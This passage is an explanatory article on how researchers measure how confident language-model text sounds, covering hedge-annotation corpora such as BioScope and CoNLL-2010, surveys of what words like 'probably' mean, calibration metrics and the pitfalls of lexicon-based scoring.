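# Automatically measuring how confident generated text sounds

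## What does it mean for a text to sound confident?

When a large language model (a program that generates text using patterns learned from existing text) answers a factual question, its wording usually signals how far the reader should rely on the answer. Words such as "probably" or "I think", which linguists call hedges, weaken a claim, while boosters such as "definitely" strengthen it. Both are epistemic markers, and a claim without any marker is a plain statement.

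Expressed confidence is how sure a text sounds to a reader, judged from its wording alone. Researchers score it by checking the text against a list of confidence markers, training a small model on human ratings, or prompting a second language model to rate the text. They use the scores mainly in honesty evaluations, which test whether a model conveys what it knows and does not know.

Suppose someone asks in which city the painter Édouard Manet was born. A model might answer in any of four ways:

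- "It was definitely Paris." (booster)
- "It was Paris." (plain statement)
- "It was probably Paris." (hedge)
- "I don't know where Manet was born." (refusal)

Manet was in fact born in Paris, so the first three answers are all correct and differ only in how sure they sound.

### Expressed confidence, intrinsic confidence and correctness

A text can sound confident and still be wrong. "It was definitely Lyon" sounds as sure as "It was definitely Paris" even when the correct answer is Paris. Intrinsic confidence is separate from both wording and correctness. It is how sure the model is, estimated without relying on its choice of words, usually by asking it the same question repeatedly. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) ask the question 20 more times and take the share of new answers that do not contradict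 the original one. If the original answer is Paris, and 12 of the 20 new answers agree while 8 name other cities, the intrinsic confidence in Paris is 0.6. They check for contradiction rather than identical meaning because a model that alternates between "Honolulu, Hawaii" and "Hawaii" as Barack Obama's birthplace is changing only the level of detail.

If the model's intrinsic confidence is 0.6, "It was definitely Paris" is correct but overstates how settled the model's answer is. A model that names Lyon in all 20 repetitions and writes "It was definitely Lyon" is wrong about Manet, but its wording matches its intrinsic confidence. Yona and colleagues imagine a model trained on conspiracy forums that has absorbed a falsehood so thoroughly that it never gives any other answer. If the model hedged in proportion to the claim's chance of being true, it would misrepresent its own state. Whether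 that hedge counts as honest depends on the standard. Calibration compares expressed confidence with correctness, while faithfulness compares it with intrinsic confidence.

Expressed confidence, intrinsic confidence and accuracy can differ widely in a real model. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) scored the written reasoning of QwQ-32B, an open model that reasons at length before answering, on HLE, a benchmark of expert-level questions. Expressed confidence averaged 0.55, but only 11% of the final answers were correct. Intrinsic confidence averaged 0.70 when estimated by resampling, 0.61 when estimated from the probabilities the model gave to candidate next words, and 0.82 when estimated by a method that also uses the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally on the way to each word. Because these estimates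 differ, a verdict of "unfaithful" depends partly on which one the evaluator picked.

### The probability a reader would assign

The definition that most recent work builds on comes from Yona and colleagues, who use the word decisiveness for expressed confidence. The decisiveness of a claim is the probability that a reader would give to its being true, judging purely from the response:

dec(A; R, Q) = Pr[A is true | R, Q]

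Here Q is the question, R is the response, and A is an assertion, meaning one claim in the response. The result lies between 0 and 1.

Each claim gets its own score, since a response may contain several. "Manet was a French painter. I think he was born in Paris, but I'm not sure" makes one plain assertion and one that is hedged twice, so a single score for both would describe neither. The score should also depend only on the response's wording. A reader who knows Manet's birthplace would bet heavily on "It was probably Paris", but that knowledge should not affect the score. (How well people can set aside what they know is a separate question.) Because the definition is based on a probability rather than a count of markers, it also covers sentences that contain none. "It was either Paris or Rouen" has no hedge word, but it gives each city a probability of about one half, which is how Yona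 and colleagues score such an answer.

The definition doesn't specify a reader, and two people can interpret "probably" differently. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents expressed confidence as a distribution of perceived probabilities. It uses the Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. The mean, α/(α + β), gives the typical reading, and the sum α + β shows how closely readers agree, which a single score would not capture. With α = 6 and β = 4, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 0.15. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the mean is still 0.6, but the standard deviation is about 0.35, which describes a phrase that some readers take as near-certainty and others as serious doubt.

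What an answer conveys depends on how people read markers such as "perhaps", even if the model uses them differently. If a model wrote "perhaps" whenever its intrinsic confidence was 0.9, anyone who knew this could interpret it correctly, but it would mislead users, who read "perhaps" as ordinary English. Models also don't use markers consistently across datasets. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this on 13 models and 11 datasets by averaging each model's intrinsic confidence over all the sentences in which it used a given marker. The averages held up tolerably on new questions from the same dataset but worse on other datasets, where the typical error for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

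### How likely, or how forceful?

Earlier work used a coarser scheme. In Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, annotators sorted a chatbot's answers to trivia questions into three classes: the answer admits not knowing, expresses uncertainty, or is confident. They labelled correctness separately, so "It was definitely Lyon" would go down as confident and wrong. The separation paid off at once, because only about 14% of the chatbot's confident answers turned out to be correct. (The chatbot, Facebook's BlenderBot, answered about 5% of all the questions correctly, so the figure is history and no guide to current models.)

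The classes were harder to apply. Many answers resembled "I don't know, but I know that…", which both admits ignorance and makes a claim. All three annotators chose the same class for only 43.6% of the answers, although at least two of them agreed on 97.6%. The chatbot's settings added to the difficulty by forcing every answer to be at least 20 tokens (words or parts of words) long, which ruled out a bare "I don't know". Mielke and colleagues therefore often merged the two less confident classes. Yona and colleagues object that a two-way split groups "I'm almost sure" with "I have no idea".

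A finer scale solves that problem but can end up measuring something else. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had coders rate 800 texts from 0 to 10 for assertiveness, which the instructions define as "how strongly and confidently the statement presents its arguments". The texts included persuasive essays, newspaper comments, posts from an online debating forum, scientific findings and model-written explanations of fact-checks. These ratings measure how forceful a text is, not how likely its wording makes a particular claim sound. Rating forcefulness makes sense for much of this material, since a newspaper comment may contain six claims or none.

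The table applies the three schemes to the Manet answers. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Answer | Class in Mielke and colleagues' scheme | Probability that "Paris" is true, from wording alone | Assertiveness, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was definitely Paris." | confident | 0.97 | 10 |
| "It was Paris." | confident | 0.93 | 7 |
| "It was probably Paris." | uncertain | 0.70 | 4 |
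| "I don't know where Manet was born." | does not know | no claim to score | 1, or 8 |

The booster makes the sentence much more forceful but barely raises the probability a reader would infer, since a reader of "It was Paris" already had no reason to doubt it. The refusal is harder to rate because it offers no city, so there is no claim whose probability a reader could estimate. Its assertiveness depends on whether the rater attends to the missing answer or to the unhesitating way the sentence reports ignorance. Ghafouri and colleagues noticed that a high rating might reflect an explanation that firmly declares a lack of information, and they ran a separate check that sorted explanations by whether they asserted that something is true, that it is false, or neither. Other researchers set a fixed score for refusals, but they chose opposite values. The judge prompt in Yona and colleagues gives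 a refusal 1.0, while Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, told their raters to give it 0.

A firm denial can sound assertive while conveying a low probability for the claim it denies. A rater could reasonably give "It is extremely unlikely that Manet was born in Paris" an 8 or 9 for assertiveness, but the wording supports a probability of perhaps 0.05 that Manet was born in Paris. Someone has to decide which claim the score is about before it can be interpreted.

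The two questions often get mixed in practice. Gani and colleagues prompt their judge with the assertiveness instructions almost word for word, then add a list of phrases ordered by probability, such as "likely" above "probable". One worked example in the prompt gives a score of 0.129 to the sentence "There's little chance that anyone other than" a certain Peruvian novelist directed the film *Mata*. That score suits the phrase "little chance" on its own, but the whole sentence means that the novelist almost certainly directed the film. It should therefore score close to 0.9 under the probability definition, and it is also fairly assertive.

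### Why not ask for a percentage?

Tao and colleagues point out that ordinary users do not ask a model to state a number next to its answer, though that would be simpler. The alternatives have practical drawbacks, since commercial providers often hide the probabilities a model computes, and resampling multiplies the price of every answer. Yona and colleagues note that people find words more intuitive than numbers, and that words can convey where the doubt comes from. For example, "It depends which Manet you mean" and "I don't recall" call for different responses from the user, but "60%" would not distinguish between them.

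A more basic reason is that the percentage a model gives on request and the wording of its ordinary answer are separate outputs. A user who never asks for a percentage sees only "It was definitely Paris". If that sentence misleads them, it does not help that the model would have given a well-judged 60% if asked.

The stated number is also an unreliable measure of intrinsic confidence. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models rate their own answers from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with the probability each model had computed for the option it chose. The average correlation across eight classification tasks was a weak 0.135, partly because some models gave nearly every answer an 8 or a 10. Stated numbers can still be useful. When Tao and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions,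 stated numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better than hedges did (0.79 against 0.67, where 0.5 is chance), even though the prompt had told the model to hedge when unsure. A percentage may therefore be the better tool for someone who only wants to filter out bad answers, but it does not measure how the answer sounds.

Researchers use terms inconsistently, which obscures this distinction. Tao and colleagues use "linguistic confidence" to mean hedging in ordinary prose, while Zhang and colleagues use it to mean a self-reported number. Ghafouri and colleagues also ask the model for a number, but they adjust it against known answers and call the result "internal certainty". The same kind of self-report is therefore treated as the model's outward language in one paper and as its inner state in another. Yeh and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the truth, while most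 others use it to mean agreement with intrinsic confidence.

### Correlation, squared error, kappa and calibration error

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfectly in step). Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman correlation uses only their order. If readers give the first three Manet answers 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 and an automatic scorer gives them 0.75, 0.70 and 0.50, the correlation is 1 even though every automatic score is 0.20 too low. The judge used by Gani and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.88 with human readings of short hedged answers, and 0.63 with the assertiveness ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues had collected for longer texts. We would expect this drop if probability and forcefulness are different things, but it does not prove that they are, because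 the texts also differ in length and subject.

Mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between two sets of scores, detects the shift that correlation misses. In the example, it is 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. Its size depends on the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, Tao and colleagues report an error of 50.68 for their trained scorer and 278.39 for GPT-5 prompted as a judge. The square roots of these errors give typical misses of about 7 and 17 points. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same errors would be 0.005 and 0.028.

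Kappa measures how well people, or a person and a program, agree when sorting items into classes, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two annotators each call 80 of 100 answers confident and agree on 90 of the 100. If they labelled at random in those proportions, they would agree on about 68, so kappa is (90 − 68) / (100 − 68), or about 0.69. In Ghafouri and colleagues' three-way check on what an explanation asserts, human and GPT-4 labels matched in 86.7% of cases, for a kappa of 0.75.

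Expected calibration error compares confidence with correctness. The evaluator groups answers by their confidence score, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Suppose 60 answers score 0.9 for how confident they sound and 45 of them (75%) are correct, while 40 score 0.6 and 20 of them (50%) are correct. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.10. The groups contain 60% and 40% of the answers, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13.

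A model's confidence can have a low calibration error and still be of little use. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

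## What do hand-labelled hedge corpora record, and can detectors reproduce it?

Researchers were labelling hedges by hand years before anyone wanted to score a chatbot's confidence. Many of them worked on information extraction, in which a program collects facts from large amounts of text. A program that gathers protein interactions from biology papers should not record "these proteins may interact" as an established fact. A yes-or-no label is enough for that job because the program only has to set hedged text aside, but scoring how confident an answer sounds requires more information than a yes-or-no label provides.

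### Labelling one sentence

In cue-and-scope annotation, people mark the word or phrase that signals uncertainty (the cue) and the stretch of the sentence that it makes uncertain (the scope). Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues (2008), in *The BioScope corpus*, set out detailed rules for doing this in medical and biological texts. One of their examples reads "Slightly increased perihilar lung markings may indicate early reactive airways disease." An annotator following the rules would take four steps:

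1. Decide whether the sentence presents something as merely possible. It does, since the patient may or may not have the disease.
2. Mark the smallest unit that expresses the uncertainty. "May" and "indicate" can each hedge a claim without the other, so they are two cues. "Raises the question of" would be a single cue, because none of its words is a hedge alone.
3. Extend each scope as far as the grammar allows. The scope of a verb or an auxiliary such as "may" normally runs from that word to the end of its clause. The scope of "may" is therefore "may indicate early reactive airways disease", and the scope of "indicate" sits inside it.
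4. Leave the rest unmarked. The lung markings fall outside both scopes, so the increase in them counts as fact.

The same rules divide "Manet was a French painter who may have been born in Paris" into a fact about his profession and a possibility about his birthplace. Scope is useful for generated text because it ties a hedge to the claim it weakens. But the labels don't record how strong the hedge is. If "may have been born" were changed to "was probably born", the sentence would still have one cue and count as uncertain.

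Annotators also have to judge words in context. "Appear" is often a hedge, but not in a sentence about fruit-fly larvae that usually appear two days later than their siblings. The word "or" was a cue in 98% of its occurrences in radiology reports, where it typically separates two candidate diagnoses, but in only 9% in biology abstracts. A detector that learned about "or" from the radiology reports would wrongly flag many uses of it in the abstracts.

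### How well the BioScope annotators agreed

BioScope contains 20,924 sentences: 6,383 from radiology reports, 11,871 from abstracts and 2,670 from nine full papers. The share of sentences with a hedge ranges from 13% in the radiology reports to 19% in the full papers. Two linguists independently labelled the whole corpus, and the person who wrote the guidelines then settled their disagreements.

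Vincze and colleagues measured agreement with F1, which is also the usual score for hedge detectors. It combines precision (the share of marked items that are correct) with recall (the share of correct items that the annotator or program marked):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One can measure agreement between two people by treating the first person's labels as the answer key and scoring the second person's against it. The linguists' F1 scores for agreement on cues, on a scale from 0 to 100, were 84.0 in radiology reports, 79.1 in abstracts and 77.6 in full papers. When both ends of the scope had to match exactly, the scores were 81.9, 76.7 and 62.5. These figures are not comparable with kappa, because F1 does not correct for chance agreement. Even trained linguists with written rules fairly often disagreed about which words are hedges, and agreeing on what those hedges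 cover was harder still in long scientific sentences.

### The CoNLL-2010 competition

Two years later the BioScope team ran a public competition, which Farkas, Vincze and colleagues (2010) describe in *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task*. Twenty-three teams built detectors. One task was to sort sentences into certain and uncertain, separately for biology papers and Wikipedia. A single cue made the whole sentence uncertain. A harder task, on biology papers only, was to find each cue and its exact scope. The biology training data came from BioScope, and the test data from 15 new articles. Two linguists again labelled the new material, and a chief annotator resolved their differences.

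| Task | Training sentences | Test sentences (uncertain) | Best system: precision / recall | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain sentences, biology | 14,541 | 5,003 (790) | 85.0 / 87.7 | 86.4 |
| Uncertain sentences, Wikipedia | 11,111 | 9,634 (2,234) | 72.0 / 51.7 | 60.2 |
| Cues with exact scope, biology | 14,541 | 5,003 (790) | 59.6 / 55.2 | 57.3 |

A program that labelled every sentence uncertain would score 27.3 on the biology test and 37.6 on the Wikipedia test, so the gap between the two domains is wider relative to that baseline than in the raw scores. The best system on the Wikipedia test missed roughly 1,080 of the 2,234 uncertain sentences, almost half.

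By 2010, the best program seemed to spot hedges in biology papers about as well as a trained beginner. Its F1 for finding the cues was 81.3. In BioScope's full papers, the less experienced of the two linguists scored 81.5 against the final labels, and the more experienced one scored 90.8. The comparison is rough because the articles differ and the linguists' own choices helped determine the final labels.

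Teams did less well at finding the scope, partly because the scoring was strict. A scope got no credit if it included an extra bracketed citation, or if its boundaries were right but the team had marked the wrong cue word. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a hedge applies to the claim about Manet's birthplace could tolerate these errors, so the score of 57.3 probably understates how useful the scopes would be.

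### Weasel words

Wikipedia's editors use "weasel words" to mean phrasing that seems to say something important but is vague or unsupported. Farkas and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the taste of a diet cola that begins "Some people claim" but doesn't identify those people. Their annotators labelled weasel words as the uncertainty cues in the Wikipedia text.

In the Wikipedia data, the "uncertain" category is much broader than hedging. It includes "probably" and "may", but also vague quantities ("many", "various"), generalisations ("widely"), praise ("legendary", "excellent") and boosters, which assert that something is obvious ("clearly", "obviously"). A sentence can therefore be labelled uncertain because it sounds too confident, whereas a measure of expressed confidence should score it as confident.

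Weasel words are hard to detect for two reasons. First, no short list covers them, because annotators marked the whole noun phrase around a vague quantity, which produced cues as specific as "some of schumann's best choral writing". Second, the same words are acceptable when the context justifies them, so the label depends on both the wording and whether support is missing. The few teams that submitted individual Wikipedia cues reached an F1 of at most 36.5, compared with 81.3 for biology. The best system for Wikipedia sentences classified each sentence by its words, ignoring their order, and did not try to locate cues.

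Progress since then has been slow. Katerenchuk and Levitan (2024), in *You Should Probably Read This*, raised the best Wikipedia score from 67.5 to 70.2 with a small neural network. They chose this network after running all their models on the test data, which favours lucky results; the best of the three models they had selected beforehand scored 69.7. They also trained a network given only each word's part of speech (noun, verb, adverb and so on). It scored 55.7, which would have placed sixth in 2010. A detector can evidently score fairly well on this corpus by recognising sentence structures that tend to accompany weasel words, without access to what the sentence means.

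Farkas and colleagues give no agreement figure for the Wikipedia labels, but *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (Choi, Tan and colleagues, 2012) gives an indication. Its two annotators applied the competition's rules to 200 sentences about genetically modified crops, with a kappa of 0.67. One disputed sentence said that cassava production had increased "more than threefold", and one annotator took "more than" as a sign of uncertainty. The phrase is imprecise, but it would lead few readers to doubt that production had tripled.

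### Certain, probable or possible, and according to whom

Other corpora label events instead of words. In FactBank, a corpus that Saurí and Pustejovsky published in 2009, annotators recorded whether the text presents an event as certain, probable or possible, and according to whom. In "The curator says Manet was probably born in Paris," the curator presents Manet's birth in Paris as probable, while the writer takes no position on it.

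FactBank led to a prediction task that Lee, Soon and Siew (2022) summarise in *Crude Oil-related Events Extraction and Processing*. A program gives each event a score from +3 to −3, which combines how certain the text is with whether it affirms or denies the event. Of these schemes, this one comes closest to the probability a reader would assign. "It is extremely unlikely that Manet was born in Paris" belongs near −3, however forceful it sounds. A score of 0 could mean either that the text presents the chances as even or that it takes no position.

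The table applies the published rules to four invented sentences.

| Sentence | BioScope rules | Wikipedia rules | Factuality of "Manet was born in Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Manet was probably born in Paris." | uncertain | uncertain | probable, according to the writer |
| "Some people say Manet was born in Paris." | no hedge | uncertain | certain, according to "some people" |
| "Manet was clearly born in Paris." | no hedge | uncertain, if nothing supports it | certain, according to the writer |
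| "Manet was born in Paris or Rouen." | uncertain | no weasel word | possible, according to the writer |

Many event corpora use coarser labels than FactBank. In Lee and colleagues' corpus of crude oil news, each event is labelled "asserted" or "other", with a separate label for negation. When a report says that Saudi Arabia is unlikely to make deep enough production cuts, the cuts are labelled negative and "other", and these labels do not record the degree of doubt in "unlikely". Annotators of the Genia Event corpus marked whole biological events as uncertain or negated, while the BioScope team marked cues and scopes. *Linguistic scope-based and biological event-based speculation and negation annotations* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2011) compares the two approaches.

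Labels with several levels may still measure something other than confidence. *A Scalable and Adaptive Method for Finding Semantically Equivalent Cue Words* (Chen, Song and Heo, 2017) describes a three-level scheme for biomedical events whose lowest level covers both events that the writer doubts and events that occur rarely. The scheme therefore puts "This drug rarely causes nausea" in the same class as "This drug might cause nausea", although only the second expresses doubt.

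### UnScientify and uncertainty in science

Ningrum, Mayr and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Scientific Uncertainty*, use a wider definition, under which a sentence is uncertain if it explicitly expresses missing or insufficient knowledge, or a lack of precision, about its subject. They labelled 975 sentences from 312 articles in medicine, biology, social science and general science journals, and found 434 of them uncertain. Two annotators worked independently and then resolved their disagreements by discussion, and a third person decided the rare cases that remained. The agreed labels do not show how often the two annotators initially disagreed.

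Their detector, UnScientify, uses hand-written patterns and works in four stages:

1. It cleans the text, replaces citations with a standard marker and analyses the grammar.
2. It compares the sentence with up to 89 patterns in 12 groups. Some groups cover familiar hedges ("There may also be behavioral effects"), while others cover predictions, hypotheses, conflicts with earlier studies and findings that may not generalise.
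3. It looks for wording that cancels the uncertainty, such as a statement that the scores confirm a hypothesis.
4. It uses citations and phrases such as "our study" to decide whether the uncertainty belongs to the authors, to earlier research or to both. Ningrum and colleagues had not yet tested how accurately it does this.

UnScientify classified 80.8% of the sentences correctly. RoBERTa, a language model that Ningrum and colleagues trained further on the labelled sentences, reached 79.9%, and GPT-4, prompted without examples, reached 73.8% at best. UnScientify's lead over RoBERTa is about nine sentences, and the test design may explain part of it. The researchers tested RoBERTa only on sentences held out from its training, but they wrote UnScientify's patterns from annotated passages and then scored it on all 975 sentences. If those passages came from the same sentences, UnScientify had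 an advantage.

UnScientify's reported precision and recall imply about 168 false alarms and 19 overlooked uncertain sentences. This doesn't fit Ningrum and colleagues' explanation that its mistakes come mainly from missing patterns, which would cause it to overlook uncertain sentences. The number overlooked is low partly because they found 880 of the 975 test sentences by searching for words on existing lists of uncertainty cues, so the test contains few sentences that express uncertainty in unlisted ways.

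For measuring expressed confidence, the labels' definition of uncertainty is a bigger obstacle than the detectors' accuracy. "The role of the public is often unclear" counts as uncertain under this scheme, but the writer is quite sure that the role is unclear. A detector trained on these labels would treat a refusal such as "I don't know where Manet was born" as a hedged claim.

### From biology papers to newspapers and generated text

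Choi and colleagues wanted to know whether supporters of genetically modified crops hedge more than opponents, but they did not get to test this because their detector failed on the new texts. They had rebuilt the system that won the Wikipedia part of the competition. In repeated tests on held-out parts of the competition's data, it scored 87.8 for biology and 69.6 for Wikipedia. On scientific abstracts and newspaper articles about the crops, the version trained on biology scored 60, the version trained on Wikipedia scored 45, and a version trained on both scored 34. This last version found 93% of the uncertain sentences, but only 21% of the sentences it flagged were uncertain.

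The test set had only 153 sentences, fewer than 40 of them uncertain, so the exact scores could easily shift by several points. It included only sentences on which both annotators agreed, so disputed cases cannot explain the drop, and scores would probably have been lower with those cases included. When Choi and colleagues adjusted the biology detector's settings to suit these test sentences, its score on the abstracts, which resembled its training data, rose from 65 to 79, but its score on the newspaper articles stayed at about 56. The detector also tended to flag long sentences, which have more room for a word that might be a cue.

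The problem also occurs outside English and with other methods. *Detecting Uncertainty Cues in Hungarian Social Media Texts* (2016) reports that domain has a significant effect when a detector moves between standard Hungarian texts and social media. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that an accurate detector for a new domain may need 3,000 to 5,000 newly labelled sentences.

Chatbot answers are a new domain in this sense, because the corpora consist largely of journal articles, clinical reports, news and encyclopedia entries. Most of this is edited prose, in which an author rarely writes "I'm not sure, but I think it's Paris". Modern language models have seen far more varied text than the detectors of 2012, which should reduce the drop, but they do not automatically apply a corpus's categories correctly. In *Aligning Uncertainty*, Kolagar and Zarcone (2024) asked GPT-4 to summarise 150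 articles from an education news site and a self-help blog, and then to tag the uncertain expressions in both the articles and its summaries. Each tag had three elements: the words marked, their grammatical type and the kind of uncertainty. Two linguists checked the tags in 15 articles and accepted 189 of 321 elements, or about 59%. After two rounds of feedback, which included the linguists' corrections to those 15 articles, GPT-4 got everything in them right. Its accuracy on two other articles was 80%.

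Some of the categories wouldn't help measure how confident text sounds, even if a detector tagged them perfectly. Following earlier linguistic work, Kolagar and Zarcone count obligations ("I have to go") and conditions ("If it rains, we'll stay in") as types of uncertainty. But a conditional sentence can sound entirely sure, as in "If you heat water to 100°C at sea level, it boils."

Yona and colleagues saw a problem with two-way splits that a more accurate detector would not fix. Even a perfect detector trained on the competition's data would give "It was very likely Paris" and "This is a wild guess, but it was possibly Paris" the same label. To tell them apart, a scorer needs either labels that record degrees of certainty, such as the ratings of scientific findings that Pei and Jurgens later collected, or a number for each hedge.

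## What probability does a word such as "probably" stand for?

In March 1951, US intelligence officials warned that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". A State Department official later asked one of them, Sherman Kent, what odds the phrase stood for. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalls answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had thought the phrase meant much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

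### From Kent's odds to a student survey

Kent proposed a fixed scale for writers. He first listed 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but gave this up because neither the evidence nor the readers could support such fine distinctions. His second version started from five levels of probability and assigned phrases to them. "Probable", "likely" and "we believe" all stood for about 75%, give or take 12 percentage points. Kent gave no number to "possible", "may", "might", "could" or "perhaps". He reserved them for events whose odds nobody could estimate, so that readers would plan for the event without inferring how likely it was.

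At around the same time, Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, measured how people read these words instead of setting a scale for writers. Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials what chance out of 100 each of 41 expressions conveyed, and counted a meaning as settled if at least 70% of respondents came within 10 points of the most common answer. "Probably" met that standard, with 90% of analysts within 10 points of 75. "Possibly" did not, because only 53% of analysts were within 10 points of the most common answer, 50. That 50 is also ambiguous, because Wark recorded a range as its mean. Someone who thought "possibly" covered anything from 10 to 90 was therefore recorded as answering 50, the same as someone who took it to mean even odds.

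Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, collected estimates from 188 people for 41 phrases. They found that the probabilities people give to opposite phrases do not add up to 1. The estimate for "quite likely" was 0.79, but the estimate for "quite unlikely" was 0.11 rather than 0.21.

Much current work on language models relies on a smaller and less formal survey, the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*. In 2019 Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider asked contacts on social media to give percentages for phrases from an old study of NATO officers. He received 2,091 responses from 123 people, or 17 per person, and most of the respondents were undergraduates. About 86% of the responses ended in 0 or 5, so the medians are round numbers that cannot separate similar phrases. "Likely", "probable" and "probably"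 all had a median of 70%.

Sileo and Moens (2022), in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, treated these medians as the agreed meanings of the phrases and tested whether language models could match them. For "certain" and "impossible", which the survey had not covered, they used Kent's values of 100% and 0%. Liu and Cohan used 16 of the 17 phrases to check the language model they used to judge expressed confidence.

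Kucharski's *CAPphrase* (2026) is a much larger alternative, with percentages for 19 phrases from more than 5,000 people who took an online quiz. They also compared phrases in pairs, and *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, also by Kucharski, reports that they split almost evenly between "could happen" and "might happen". Their readings varied most for "realistic possibility", which UK intelligence guidance defines as a 40–50% chance.

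### The 115-phrase table

A lexicon is a list of epistemic markers, often with a number for each. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) merges earlier studies, including Lichtenstein and Newman's, into a lexicon of 115 phrases that runs from "impossible" (0) to "definite" (0.99). The phrases have an average of 336 ratings each, but "possible" has 2,663, while 24 phrases, including "may" and "most likely", have 27 each.

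The table below compares some of its values, as percentages, with those from Kent and the two surveys. Wark's column shows the analysts' most common answers, and the Illinois column shows medians.

| Phrase | Kent's scale | Wark | University of Illinois | Duan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain(ly) | 93 | 90 | 95 | 92 |
| probable / probably | 75 | 75 | 70 | 68 |
| likely | 75 | 70 | 70 | 65.5 |
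| possible | no number | 50 | not asked | 46 |
| unlikely | 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| improbable | 30 | not asked | 10 | 14.5 |

The values for "almost certain" and "probable" have barely changed in six decades, but modern readers take "improbable" to mean a much lower probability than Kent intended. The Illinois page lists "may", "might" and "perhaps" beside Kent's 75%, although he refused to give them a number, so its version of his scale should be checked against the original before it is copied.

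The studies that Duan and colleagues merged had asked people different questions. Some had collected probabilities, which Duan and colleagues put directly into the table. One had reported ranges, and they took the midpoints. Another, on expressions of confidence and doubt, had used a scale from 1 to 7, which they rescaled so that 1 became 0 and 7 became 1. But a rating in the middle of a confidence scale does not mean that a claim has even odds. This conversion may explain why "don't know" has a value of 0.43, almost the same as "maybe" (0.45), even though someone who says "I don't know" has made no claim.

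Mixing the sources also put some phrases in a strange order. "Absolutely certain" (0.92) ranks below "certain" (0.962) and ties with "almost certain". "Possible" appears twice, at 0.464 and 0.520. The table also lacks "probably", "might" and "highly likely". A program that uses it must first convert "probably" to "probable", or it will miss one of the most common hedges in English.

### A lexicon scorer, step by step

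With such a table, a program can score a text in four steps:

1. Search the text for listed phrases, longest first, so that "not sure" does not count as "sure".
2. Look up the value of each phrase.
3. Average the values.
4. If the text contains no listed phrase, assign a preset value for plain statements.

For a response R with N markers, m₁ to m_N, whose values in the table are v(m₁) to v(m_N), the third step is:

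confidence(R) = [v(m₁) + … + v(m_N)] / N

Duan and colleagues use this rule but subtract each value from 1 to measure uncertainty instead of confidence. They justify the averaging with psychological research in which listeners who heard several probability terms in one statement tended to settle on a middle value. Their formula has no fourth step, so it would divide by zero on a sentence with no probability terms, such as "It was Paris."

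The table shows the scorer's results for three sentences, using the 115-phrase values and counting "probably" as "probable" and "certainly" as "certain".

| Sentence | Markers and values | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "It was probably Paris." | probably 0.682 | 0.68 |
| "I'm not sure, but it may have been Paris." | not sure 0.42, may 0.495 | 0.46 |
| "Manet was certainly a painter, and he was possibly born in Paris." | certainly 0.962, possibly 0.38 | 0.67 |

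The first score is close to the 70% that survey respondents gave. The second is questionable because the lexicon lists almost the same full phrase, "I'm not sure, but it may be", at 0.53. That is higher than the value of either part, so no average of the parts could produce it. The difference might come from the merged studies' different methods, or people may read "not sure, but" as introducing a guess rather than adding more doubt.

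The third score is wrong for Manet's birthplace. The sentence presents Paris only as a possibility, yet it scores about the same as "It was probably Paris" because the scorer averaged the claims about his profession and his birthplace. Splitting the text into claims before scoring would give 0.96 for the profession and 0.38 for the birthplace.

### Where matching words goes wrong

Negation causes the most obvious errors. "It is by no means certain that Manet was born in Paris" contains "certain", so the scorer gives it 0.96. The lexicon includes "not certain", at 0.40, but that is only one of many ways to negate the word. Subtracting the value from 1 whenever a negation appears would not work either, because "not certain" would get 0.04, a tenth of its listed value. Lichtenstein and Newman found the same lack of symmetry. Negation can also come after the hedge. In "It was probably not Paris",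 the scorer matches "probably" and returns 0.68, while the median reading of "probably not" in the Illinois survey was 25%.

Negated sentences can be hard for people to interpret too. Wark's survey included a long sentence saying that a government "is not committing itself" to a single weapons system, and asked analysts how probable such a system was. Only 18% of them came within 10 points of the most common answer, the lowest figure for any sentence in the survey.

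Many markers also have meanings unrelated to confidence. "Visitors may photograph the paintings" grants permission and expresses no doubt, but "may" lowers its score to about 0.50. The lexicon includes "rare" (0.07), "remote" (0.07) and "positive" (0.90), which are usually ordinary adjectives. "Manet made this rare etching in Paris" would therefore score 0.07, lower than "It is very unlikely that Manet made this etching in Paris" (0.12).

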